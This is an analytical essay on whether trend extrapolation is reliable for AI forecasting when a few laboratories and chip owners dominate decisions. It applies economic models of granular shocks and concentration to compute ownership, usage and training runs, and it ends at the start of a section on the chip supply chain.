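# Concentrated decisions at the AI frontier and the reliability of trend extrapolation

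## The argument in five steps

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by assuming that its past rate of change will continue. It has worked well for solar power. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how official forecasters kept expecting new installations to level off, while growth continued at about the same rate. That trend combined the decisions of millions of households, firms and utilities, so one household's delay had no visible effect on it. In contrast, the start date of the next training run at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, changed when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved it from November 2026 to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Extrapolating from earlier start dates would not have predicted that change.

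Forecasters of AI mostly extrapolate trends, a method that worked for solar power. But a few laboratories, chip makers and governments set the pace of the most capable AI systems. The argument starts from the suspicion that some of the quantities in these forecasts may depend on a few decisions, like a start date, rather than follow a steady trend, like solar power.

A *trend-like series* is a quantity whose past rate of change is a good guide to its future values. An *event-like question* is one whose answer depends on one or a few particular decisions or accidents. The number of AI chips in the world in 2030 may be trend-like, while whether a given laboratory will start a run of a given size before June is event-like, even though the chips for that run are part of the world's total.

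The *frontier* means the most capable AI models, or the largest training runs, at a given date. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). An *own shock* is a surprise that affects only one decision-maker, such as a failed training run or a chief executive's change of mind. Economists call this an idiosyncratic shock. A *common shock* affects all the decision-makers at once, as a new law or a collapse in investors' confidence might.

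### How forecasters extend AI's curves

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, describes how trend extrapolation is usually done. Research groups such as Epoch AI and METR measure training compute, scores on standard tests and algorithmic efficiency, then project the growth rates forward. Training compute for frontier models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. METR's best-known series tracks the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human professional needs for it, that a model completes on half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

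A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold in three years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its estimates in 2026 because newer models had followed a faster trend. One of its forecasters now uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, which gives 256-fold growth over the same three years. The group concedes that METR's series has flaws but still regards it as the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding.

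Other forecasters extrapolate different trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale of capability and finds that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. It extends that rate for three years to project a gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028. The paper calls this extrapolation naive because AI systems might speed up the research that produces their successors.

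Some rules apply to models above a threshold of training compute, so regulators can use counts of large models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) therefore projects how many models will pass various thresholds by 2028. Epoch AI similarly expects about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 in a conservative scenario and about 80 in an aggressive one. The uncertainty bands within each scenario come from the price-performance of hardware, the duration of training runs and the way compute is divided among models. The scenarios can reflect a particular laboratory's decision to postpone a run only as part of the general spread in the last two factors.

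Some trends track a single company from the start. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI held over $15 billion worth of compute and that this stock was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which points to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. If each further tenfold increase adds a year to construction time, the date moves to about 2035. This one assumption about lead times shifts the forecast by five years, and neither date accounts for whether OpenAI will want such a cluster or be able to pay for it.

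Careful extrapolators do ask what might stop a trend. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* considers whether companies might turn from larger runs to more efficient algorithms, or shift their compute from training models to running them. It concludes that neither is likely to slow the growth of training much, and that extending present trends to 2030 is "a strong baseline prediction". Google DeepMind commissioned the full study, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. The forecast's readers therefore include one of the few decision-makers, though that is no reason to doubt the numbers. Sarma and colleagues see a similar circularity across the industry, where the firms that invest the most are often those that predict the fastest progress, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other. They add that the scale of spending may reflect market structure as much as informed conviction.

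They also acknowledge the method's main limitation. It "assumes continuity", so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. People who rely on the trend tend to accept this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) observes that AI has so far overtaken every predicted plateau, but says one could still come. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a line which has been steady for many years often continues for another year or two, but objects that nobody knows which value on the line corresponds to which real-world event.

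*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes an "approximate continuity assumption" that general capability will not jump relative to the computation, research effort and data that go into it. The paper explicitly does not assume the same about calendar time. This makes the assumption weaker than it may look, because it would hold equally well whether a laboratory doubled its compute next month or in three years. A forecast with a date must also assume that the inputs will grow steadily from year to year, and people decide how fast they grow.

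### The premises

No published work seems to set out the whole argument. Its parts come from AI forecasting and from economics, where the question is when surprises at individual firms wash out of a total. Put together, they run as follows:

1. A series extrapolates well when it sums many small decisions that people take largely independently of one another.
2. Frontier training compute, the supply of AI chips and the release of leading models depend on few decisions.
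3. A few decisions do not average out.
4. So a smooth past in these series is weak evidence of a smooth future.
5. So forecasters should treat these series partly as they treat particular events.

The argument is not valid as it stands, because premise 1 gives only a sufficient condition for good extrapolation. Even if many independent decisions make a curve steady, having few decisions need not make it unsteady. A planet's orbit, for example, involves no decisions and extrapolates extremely well. The argument therefore depends on premise 3 and on a further premise missing from the list, that nothing else smooths these series. Most of the serious objections target that missing premise.

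The step from 3 to 4 also needs support. If a few laboratories often had large shocks of their own, the past curve would have been rough. It was fairly smooth, which is some evidence that the shocks are small. A defender of the argument must then hold that the shocks are large but rare, or that concentration increased too recently for the record to show its effect. The short record makes this easier to defend. In *Straight lines on graphs*, the METR researcher joelbkr counts about 20 effective data points in the time-horizon series, too few to reliably distinguish a break in the trend from noise. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new point carried a 5% chance of a break. The chance of no break in 20 points would be 0.95^20, or about 36%, so an unbroken record would not be surprising. Yet a forecast ten points ahead would have about a 40% chance of running into a break.

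Premise 1 would lose its point if trends were generally as steady when three firms decided as when three million buyers did. Birth rates fit the premise well enough. Couples decide separately, and in the cases that Astral Codex Ten collects, the decline continued at a constant rate while United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected it to flatten. Those couples share an economy and many customs, but the premise allows for this because a shared cause that changes slowly produces a trend, and only the surprises have to be largely separate.

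Whether Premise 2 holds depends on what one counts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives 2 publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025 and about 30 above 10^25. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, although the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. So if dozens of independent buyers turned out to determine the demand for chips, the premise would be false for chips but could still be true for the largest training runs. The idea that crowded research fields advance smoothly and small ones in jumps has a similar problem, since almost any field is small if it is defined narrowly enough.

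Even a few decisions might cancel out if one firm's delay prompted another to hurry, which would refute premise 3. Evidence that firms' decisions tend to move in the same direction would strengthen the premise. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as having converged on a single growth-driven strategy guided by *scaling laws*, the regularities that link the size of a model to its performance. If that strategy stopped working, all three firms would learn it at about the same time, and their decisions would behave more like a single decision.

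Testing premise 4 would require a collection of concentrated industries with long, smooth records and a count of how often their curves later broke. If they broke no more often than the curves of dispersed industries, the premise would be wrong. Until that is done, an alternative to the premise is Lindy's law, which Astral Codex Ten recommends to anyone who knows nothing about a trend's causes. Under this law, a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version used there, a trend of age *T* survives a further *s* years with probability *T*/(*T* + *s*). Counting the present era of AI from 2019 gives *T* = 7, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

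That formula doesn't include the number of decision-makers. But Astral Codex Ten offers the rule only for conditions of true ignorance, and holds that the best forecast comes from understanding the process behind the trend. That understanding surely includes knowing that a handful of companies generate the trend, rather than a few million households. Premise 4 requires only that this should lower a forecaster's confidence in the line, by an unspecified amount.

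Premise 5 fails if forecasters who study particular decisions are less accurate than forecasters who simply extend the trend line, and there is some evidence that they are. In joelbkr's experience, most people begin by distrusting straight lines on graphs and accept them only after the lines have proved more accurate than their own guesses. Astral Codex Ten describes a university team that fitted curves to METR's data in early 2026 and projected a slowdown, but the next model to appear did not fit the projection. This evidence is anecdotal, and neither case concerns a forecast about a named company's decision, but it is a reason to keep using trend extrapolation. The word "partly" in premise 5 leaves room for doing so. joelbkr's own rough picture is mixed, with capabilities improving at some general pace and the major companies able to direct additional progress to fields they choose.

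The argument is most open to criticism at its missing premise, that nothing else smooths these series. One reply is that rivals substitute for one another, so if one laboratory waits, a competitor sets the next record soon afterwards. Amodei said in remarks carried by ABC News that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a similar gap from test scores. A small number of firms could also plan a smooth path by keeping to an agreed or legislated pace of the sort that Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They have not done so yet, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complained to Fortune (2026) of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Finally, a small number of firms is easier to watch. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own the most computing power from Nvidia, the leading designer of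 AI processors, and Epoch AI (2026) estimates their holdings from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending figures.

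## Why many small decisions average out and a few large ones may not

Premises 1 and 3 are about averaging, and arithmetic can settle much of both. Marginal Revolution's *Is Real Business Cycle Theory Dead?* begins with an economist who has the same office and computer every day but whose output still varies, because a reporter calls or no good idea comes. A whole economy's output varies far less. The standard explanation is the *law of large numbers*, the theorem that the average of many independent quantities settles near its expected value.

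Suppose that *N* actors of equal size make up a total, such as the world's stock of AI chips. In a given year each actor's holdings grow by a shared trend rate *g* plus an own shock. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, which measures their typical size, is σ. The total grows by the average of the *N* growth rates. When the shocks are independent, the variance of their sum (the square of its standard deviation) is *N*σ². Dividing the sum by *N* to get an average divides the variance by *N*², which leaves σ²/*N*. The standard deviation of the total's growth is therefore

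σ / √*N*

If each actor's growth typically differs from the trend by 30 percentage points, total growth typically differs from it by 3 points with a hundred actors and by 0.03 points with a million.

Averaging across actors does not affect the trend rate *g*, because every actor shares it. Premise 1 therefore holds only where *g* changes slowly, no matter how many actors there are.

### Unequal actors

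The 1/√*N* rule breaks down when some actors are much larger than others. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, worked out the consequences for national economies. Let *s*ᵢ be actor *i*'s share of the total. A shock to that actor now moves the total in proportion to *s*ᵢ, so it adds *s*ᵢ²σ² to the variance. Adding up all the actors gives σ² times the sum of the squared shares. That sum is the *Herfindahl index*, *H*, and the total's volatility (the standard deviation of its growth) is

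σ√*H*

With *N* equal actors, *H* is *N* × (1/*N*)² = 1/*N*, which gives the simple rule again. With a single actor, *H* is 1 and nothing averages out.

Moran and Riccaboni (2024), in *Compositional Growth Models*, call 1/*H* the effective number of independent units, where *H* is the sum of the squared shares. Five hypothetical companies with shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% have an *H* of 0.265, so they average out only as well as 3.8 equal companies would. Replacing the two smallest companies with a thousand tiny firms would raise the effective number only to 4.1, so a total can be very concentrated even when it has many participants.

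Gabaix estimated the size of this effect for the United States. Among the 100 largest firms, growth in sales per employee had a standard deviation of about 12% a year. If the economy consisted of a million equal firms with that volatility, their own shocks would move the total by only 0.012% a year, far too little to explain fluctuations in output of around 1%. Economists had therefore attributed those fluctuations to common shocks. But the actual √*H* of American firms in 2008 was 5.3%, which gives productivity fluctuations of 0.63% a year, about fifty times as much. He multiplied this by 2.6 to account for how firms then adjust their use of labour and capital, which gave 1.7% for gross domestic product (GDP).

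His more general result describes how volatility changes as an economy gains firms. The sizes of American firms roughly follow *Zipf's law*, under which the second-largest firm is about half the size of the largest, the third-largest a third, and so on. If the smallest of *N* firms has size 1, the largest has size *N*. Their total size is *N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*), or roughly *N* ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The largest firm's share is then about 1/ln *N*, and volatility falls at the same slow rate. Going from a million firms to a hundred million would cut volatility by nine-tenths under the 1/√*N* rule but by only a quarter under Zipf's law. In simulations of a million firms that follow Zipf's law, the median volatility was 1.4% a year.

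To test whether single firms affect national growth in practice as well as in theory, Gabaix took the 100 largest American firms outside oil, energy and finance for each year from 1951 to 2008. He subtracted the group's average productivity growth from each firm's growth, weighted the remainder by the firm's sales relative to GDP, and added up the results. This sum, which he called the granular residual, accounted for about a third of the variation in growth of output per head, though the exact fraction depended on the specification.

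The ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970 was such a shock. It cut the company's sales by 31% and its productivity, relative to its industry, by about 20%. The company's sales the year before had equalled 2.5% of GDP, so the direct effect was about half a percentage point of GDP. With an estimated multiplier of three for knock-on effects, the strike accounts for about half of that year's shortfall in growth. Sales rose by 36% in 1971, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have missed the effect of the strike in 1970 but need not have been far off for 1975.

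### Challenges to the one-third estimate

The weakest step in the estimate is separating shocks to individual firms from shocks common to all of them. Gabaix explains his method with an imaginary economy in which one firm makes half of all output and a million small firms make the rest. Output rises by 3%, the large firm grows by 6%, and a sample of 99 small firms grows by about zero on average. A common shock of 3% is very unlikely, because the small firms would have needed enough separate bad luck to cancel it, so the growth must have come from the large firm.

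This reasoning relies on the law of large numbers to isolate the common shock, so it works only with many small firms, which frontier AI does not have. If five equal laboratories had independent shocks of 30%, their average would typically differ from the common shock by 13% just by chance. An observer could hardly tell a bad year for the whole field from a bad year at two of the laboratories.

Even with American data, Gabaix called his results provisional, because a large firm may respond to common shocks more strongly than its size suggests. Marginal Revolution describes his decomposition as plausible but "debatable". Gabaix also capped firms' deviations from average growth at 20% in either direction, to stop mergers and similar events from dominating the data. The cap removes some real shocks too, so his estimate is a poor guide to the effect of the largest surprises, which matter most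 to the argument about AI.

The one-third figure also depends on large firms being about as volatile as smaller ones. *Revisiting the Origins of Business Cycles With the Size-Variance Relationship* (Yeh 2025) uses data on all American employers to estimate how volatility falls as firms grow. Because the largest firms are the least volatile, their own shocks explain only 15% of fluctuations in the American economy. Yeh calls this a lower bound, but an earlier plain-language account, *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?* (Yeh 2021), said "at most 15 percent", so it is safer to read the figure as an estimate than as an upper or lower bound.

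*Are firm-level idiosyncratic shocks important for U.S. aggregate volatility?*, an earlier working paper from the same research, suggests that large firms are steadier because they have market power. Their customers are less sensitive to price, so a change in productivity moves the firms' output less. AI laboratories whose closest rivals are only months behind may not have much of that protection.

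French data weaken Yeh's objection, because the result depends on the largest firms, and in French manufacturing their volatility hardly falls with size. *Rethinking volatility scaling in firm growth* (Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi, 2025) uses about 1.7 million yearly observations of manufacturing firms. Below €350,000 in annual sales, volatility fell steeply, roughly with the square root of size. Above that threshold the decline nearly stopped. A firm a hundred times larger than another would be an estimated 20% to 30% less volatile, compared with 90% under full diversification. The threshold is illustrative, and the exact slopes depend on it.

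The newest challenge comes from Mandel and Veetil (2026), who point out in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* that the standard calculation assumes the economy adjusts fully to one set of shocks before the next arrives. In practice the shocks overlap. A company that cancels a data centre in March might reverse the decision in June, before its suppliers have cut much output, so neither decision would have its full effect on total output. In a synthetic network built to match American firm sizes and trade between industries, this overlap made volatility about ten times smaller.

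That result would seriously weaken premise 3 if it carried over to AI, where chip orders and construction take years to work through. But it concerns growth rates, and a forecast for 2030 usually concerns a level. Slower adjustment stretches each shock over more years, so more shocks accumulate in the level. Mandel and Veetil find that the spread of levels grows as adjustment slows, though less than it would with full adjustment. Their model also has no unsold stocks. In earlier models where inventories pile up, passing through a network over time amplified shocks.

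Other evidence suggests that single firms matter more than their size implies. In *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean studied all French firms from 1990 to 2007 and found that firm-specific shocks contributed about as much to the volatility of total sales as shocks common to a sector or the country. The links between firms mattered about twice as much as the size of the largest firms. When an accident at a supplier disrupts its customers, a shock that began at one company can look like a common shock in the totals.

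Countries also differ in the way the formula predicts. In *Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies*, Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that smaller countries had more concentrated sales and more volatile growth. A country with a tenth of another's output was typically about 40% more volatile, after allowing for income per head. In New Zealand, the dairy company Fonterra accounted for a fifth of exports. Small countries differ from large ones in other ways, so the pattern supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

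The dispute over 15% or a third concerns an economy with millions of firms, where √*H* is 5.3%. For five equal actors, √*H* is 45%. Each actor's own shocks would have to fall to about 1.4% a year for their total to vary as little as American productivity, which Gabaix puts at 0.63%. Even if large AI companies are several times steadier than ordinary firms, a group that small would not average out its shocks nearly as well as the American economy does. These challenges therefore do not refute Premise 3, provided that the few actors are independent.

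### When the actors move together

Suppose that every pair of actors has the same correlation, ρ, between their shocks. A correlation of 0 means that one actor's surprise tells an observer nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that all the surprises are the same. The variance of the total now has two parts. The actors' separate variances contribute σ²*H*, as before. Each pair of different actors *i* and *j* adds ρσ²*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, counted once in each order. Because the shares add up to 1, the products *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ for all such pairs add up to 1 − *H*. The variance is therefore σ²[*H* + ρ(1 − *H*)], and rearranging gives a volatility of

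σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*)

The *effective number of decisions* is the number of equal, independent decision-makers that would produce the same variability. It equals 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*). The table uses an illustrative σ of 30%.

| Correlation ρ | Volatility, five equal actors | Volatility, a million equal actors | Effective number, five actors | Effective number, a million actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 0.03% | 5 | 1,000,000 |
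| 0.1 | 15.9% | 9.5% | 3.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 23.2% | 21.2% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 28.8% | 28.5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When shocks are independent, they average out far better across a million actors than across five. At a correlation of 0.5, this difference nearly disappears, because a million actors average out only as well as two independent ones. For any positive correlation ρ, the effective number of independent actors cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many there are. Having many actors therefore does not make a trend reliable when they move together, and concentrating decisions among a few adds little risk.

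Among five equal actors, shocks specific to each actor contribute more than half of the variance only if ρ, the correlation between any two actors' shocks, is below one-sixth. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do follow a single strategy, as Axios reported, ρ for large changes of plan could be well above one-sixth, and replacing three laboratories with thirty that believed the same thing would hardly make the trend safer. The usual contrast between solar panels and AI would then be misleading, because the variety of solar buyers' circumstances would protect the solar trend more than their number does.

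Even very small correlations between firms matter in a large economy. Gabaix found correlations of only 0.02 to 0.07 among the 100 largest American firms and concluded, correctly, that most of a firm's variation is specific to that firm. But with a correlation of 0.023 and his volatility of 12%, the formula implies that a million equal firms would still fluctuate together by 1.8% a year, more than the 0.63% he derived from concentration alone. The comparison isn't entirely fair to him, because links between firms can spread one firm's shock to many others. In one such model he describes, more than 90% of the variance in output appears as firms moving together, although every shock begins at a single firm.

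Correlation can also be negative, as it would be if one laboratory's delay prompted another to hurry. Only in this respect can a small group be steadier than a large one. Five equal actors could have a correlation as low as −0.25, where their shocks would cancel exactly. At −0.1 their volatility would be 10.4%, compared with 13.4% for independent actors. A million actors can't all offset one another, because if two of them each move against a third, they tend to move together. Gabaix notes that shocks would be negatively correlated if firms mainly took customers from one another, but the correlations he measured were positive. It would take similar measurements to tell whether AI laboratories differ.

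Fast growth also limits how far a shock sets a series back. At fourfold growth a year, a 23% shortfall puts the series only about two months behind trend. If shocks are independent from one year to the next, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so after four years it doubles to about four months, while the trend multiplies the series by 256. Even if Premise 3 is true, it may therefore make little difference to a forecast of total computing power in 2030, unless the shocks are much larger than the assumed 30% or change the growth rate itself.

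Very large shocks are more common among firms than a bell curve would suggest. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024) found in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* that companies listed on American stock markets had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of their sales rising or falling by a factor of more than 150 in a year. Small firms account for much of that, but extreme growth rates among large firms were still more frequent than a bell curve predicts, even after the researchers adjusted for each firm's usual volatility. One such event has little effect on the average of many independent actors of similar size, but it breaks the trend when there are only five. A series with a modest standard deviation can still have a small chance of such a jump.

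### Other sources of smoothness

A handful of firms could still produce a smooth curve if progress had many parts. For example, engineers work on an airliner's wings, engines and software at the same time, so the aircraft improves even while one team is stuck. Today's AI models have fairly uniform designs, which leaves few separate parts of the design to improve. Engineers have more to work on around the model, in chips, networking, training software, data and the many settings they choose before a run begins. Success in one of these areas does not depend closely on success in another.

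The number of discoveries may matter more than the number of parts. If a hundred equally useful improvements arrive at random in a typical year, the yearly count will vary by about √100 = 10, or 10%. With four a year, it will vary by about 50%. When improvements differ in value, the Herfindahl index applies again, with discoveries in place of firms. If one discovery supplies half of a year's progress, that progress cannot be very predictable, even if ninety-nine small discoveries supply the rest. This explanation therefore works only if large discoveries are rare, or at least if researchers make most of them early in a field's life, when they are easiest to find.

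A third possibility is that progress follows the growth of shared knowledge. Researchers learn at a fairly steady rate, read each other's work and change employers, so a discovery might arrive when the field is ready for it, whichever laboratory makes it. This would keep a curve smooth regardless of the number of firms, and it would contradict the argument's missing premise that nothing else smooths these series. It is hard to test because nobody measures the knowledge separately from the progress it is supposed to explain. Laboratories that rely on the same knowledge could also all reach the same dead end at once.

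All three explanations apply better to the quality of AI research than to the amount companies spend on it. A thousand small improvements in training software can steadily make models more efficient, but they cannot start a training run that a chief executive has postponed. A forecast that combines algorithmic efficiency with training compute may need to treat the two differently, even if both have been equally smooth so far.

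Gabaix argues that shocks to the parts of a large firm do not average out as they would across independent businesses. If Walmart doubled its number of supermarkets, its percentage volatility would not fall as it would if the shops were independent, because the new shops would inherit Walmart's shocks. One head office chooses the suppliers, prices and strategy for all of them. The same objection may apply to AI laboratories. A defender of trend extrapolation can argue that five laboratories represent thousands of decisions, since each contains many teams, projects and suppliers, and perhaps thousands of efforts, but this assumes that those efforts succeed or fail more or less separately.

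Company data can help test the two pictures. If a firm were a collection of equal, independent units, its volatility would fall with the square root of its size, or size to the power −0.5. If every unit were hit by the same shocks, volatility would not fall at all. Moran and colleagues find a power of about −0.2, with the largest firms more volatile than even that slow decline predicts. If volatility fell at that rate between a one-unit firm and a firm with a thousand such units, the larger firm would be as steady as about 16 independent units. The nearly flat slopes that Fontanelli and colleagues found for larger French firms would reduce that number to two or three. Large firms therefore behave as if they made more than one independent decision, but far fewer than a thousand.

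The slow decline doesn't by itself prove that a firm's shocks affect its units, because it could also arise if a few products bring in most of the revenue, which raises *H* inside the firm. Moran and colleagues found that models built on that idea failed to match several features of the data, so the cause remains unclear. Moran and Riccaboni add that managers have reasons to split a company into roughly independent divisions, though outside forces may let some divisions grow too large and leave their fortunes correlated. For simplicity, their models leave out shocks to the whole firm, which are the shocks at issue here.

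None of these studies examined AI laboratories, which could be more or less diversified than a retailer. A laboratory's research projects probably fail independently much of the time, but they share one budget and one pool of chips, and a single large run can use much of both. If the projects' outcomes had a correlation of even 0.1, the formula would cap their effective number at ten, however many projects the laboratory had.

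## How few organisations decide: computing power, chips and export licences

The chips that a laboratory's projects share usually belong to another company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, which buy from chip designers. The designers depend on a handful of manufacturers and, for some sales, on a government licence. Premise 2 is that few decisions govern frontier AI. The number varies by layer of the supply chain and, by the effective-number formula, ranges from around thirty for the use of computing power to one for the machines that print the finest circuits.

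### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls these companies *hyperscalers* because they run the largest data centres. The estimate measures computing power in *H100-equivalents*, which compare a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100 processor. A chip with 2.3 times the H100's peak rate counts as 2.3 H100s, although its real advantage depends on the task.

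According to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which used Epoch AI's data, Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Chip companies had sold about 20 million in total, so the five companies' shares were roughly 25%, 17.5%, 12.5%, 11% and 5%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.124. If countless tiny owners held the rest, *H* would also be 0.124, and the effective number of owners, 1/*H*, would be 8.1.

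The other owners cannot change that number much. The sixth-largest is probably CoreWeave, which does little besides rent out AI chips, with an estimated 850,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4%. Even if owners as large as CoreWeave held all the remaining chips, *H* would rise only to 0.136 and the effective number would fall to 7.4.

Errors in the largest shares matter more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 4.25 million to 5.85 million for Google's holdings. With the other figures held fixed, the low end gives 9.4 effective owners and the high end gives 6.8. Epoch AI's newsletter also put the five companies' combined share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, a few points below the 71% and 63% in its data. So the estimate can't be much more precise than "seven to nine equal owners".

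With eight equal owners, √*H* is about 35%. If each owner's holdings typically ended up 30% away from trend, and the owners acted independently, the world total would typically miss its trend by about 10.6%. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and at that pace a 10.6% shortfall is a delay of about five weeks. So the premise is true of chip ownership, but it does little to weaken a forecast of the world's chips in 2030.

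Recent purchases are less concentrated than the stock of chips. Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.083, so Nvidia had at most twelve effective customers. This count is higher than the one for owners of all chips because Google and Amazon also design chips for their own use.

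Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating its market. Projects that foreign governments champion as "sovereign AI", mostly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, brought in another 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, the five hyperscalers' share slipped to slightly over half because other customers' purchases grew faster. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating the rise from 63% to 71%.

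### Who uses them, and who decides on a training run

Owners often buy chips for other companies to use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and *inference* (running finished models for users).

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
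| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million. Their share should be measured against chips in operation, because some of the 20 million were still in warehouses or half-built data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operating stock at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two, which makes the five developers' share 38% or 51%. Epoch AI thinks they probably had less than half.

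The rest went to smaller laboratories, to models for images, biology and robotics, and to the *recommender systems* that choose which posts and advertisements people see. With the 16 million figure, the five developers' squared shares add up to only 0.033, which allows for at most 31 effective users. The true number is probably well below that, because Google and Meta run some of the largest recommender systems, so their managements also decide on much of the rest.

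Among the five developers alone, *H* is 0.22 and the effective number is 4.5. Their share of the total may also grow quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. *H* would then be at least 0.32, equivalent to at most about three effective users. With only about 20% of the world's computing power left to others, the two companies could not keep growing faster than world supply for long.

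When computing power is rented, its owner and its user make separate decisions. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equalled almost a quarter of all the computing power Anthropic had been using five months earlier. The deal changed neither the world's total computing power nor the share SpaceX owned, so forecasts of the world total could safely have ignored it. But it greatly increased the capacity available to Anthropic, and extrapolating from Anthropic's past capacity could not have predicted it.

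A developer doesn't control all the computing power that runs its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and OpenAI probably can't reassign them to research. Epoch AI excludes these chips from its estimate for OpenAI but includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, perhaps 10% of the company's total, because Anthropic pays for them.

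A company with enough computing power for a large training run must still decide to start one. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference and half for research. In 2024, it used most of its research share for experiments rather than final training runs. The largest run in Epoch AI's public records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents ran at a third of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.15 × 10^21 operations a second and finish a run of that size in five days.

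OpenAI could not really have done this, because its chips are in many places and about a billion people use its products. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a three-way choice between *pretraining* (the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of data), later training and inference. In the year before GPT-5, companies would not have had enough chips in one location for a much larger pretraining run even if they had given up the other uses. Still, the arithmetic shows that a developer's stock of chips is only loosely tied to the size of its largest run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, yet the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000, and it never released the resulting model.

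Few models each year use nearly as much training compute as the largest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found that from 2020 to 2023, three to five models a year were within a factor of about three of the largest, and seven to nineteen were within a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median of three a year within a factor of ten, which is lower because it covers years back to 2010. Both sources count models, and one company can train several, so the number of companies is smaller still.

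The largest run's share of all training compute is another measure of concentration. If that run takes half of the total, there can be at most two runs of its size; if it takes 5%, there can be twenty. GPT-3 took 46% of the compute used to train notable released models in 2020. Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022, and Google's Gemini Ultra took about 37% in 2023. Squaring 37% gives an *H* of at least 0.137, which means no more than about seven effective runs. By 2024 the largest run's share had fallen to about 10%, which is too small to infer almost anything about the number of effective runs.

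Forecasts of this concentration vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest until 2028, with a 90% interval of roughly 6 to 35. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 have 3, 11 or 56 such models. The scenario with three assumes that only one or two developers keep up the investment, so the number of decision-makers in 2030 depends on the investment decisions a few developers make before then.

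### The chip supply chain

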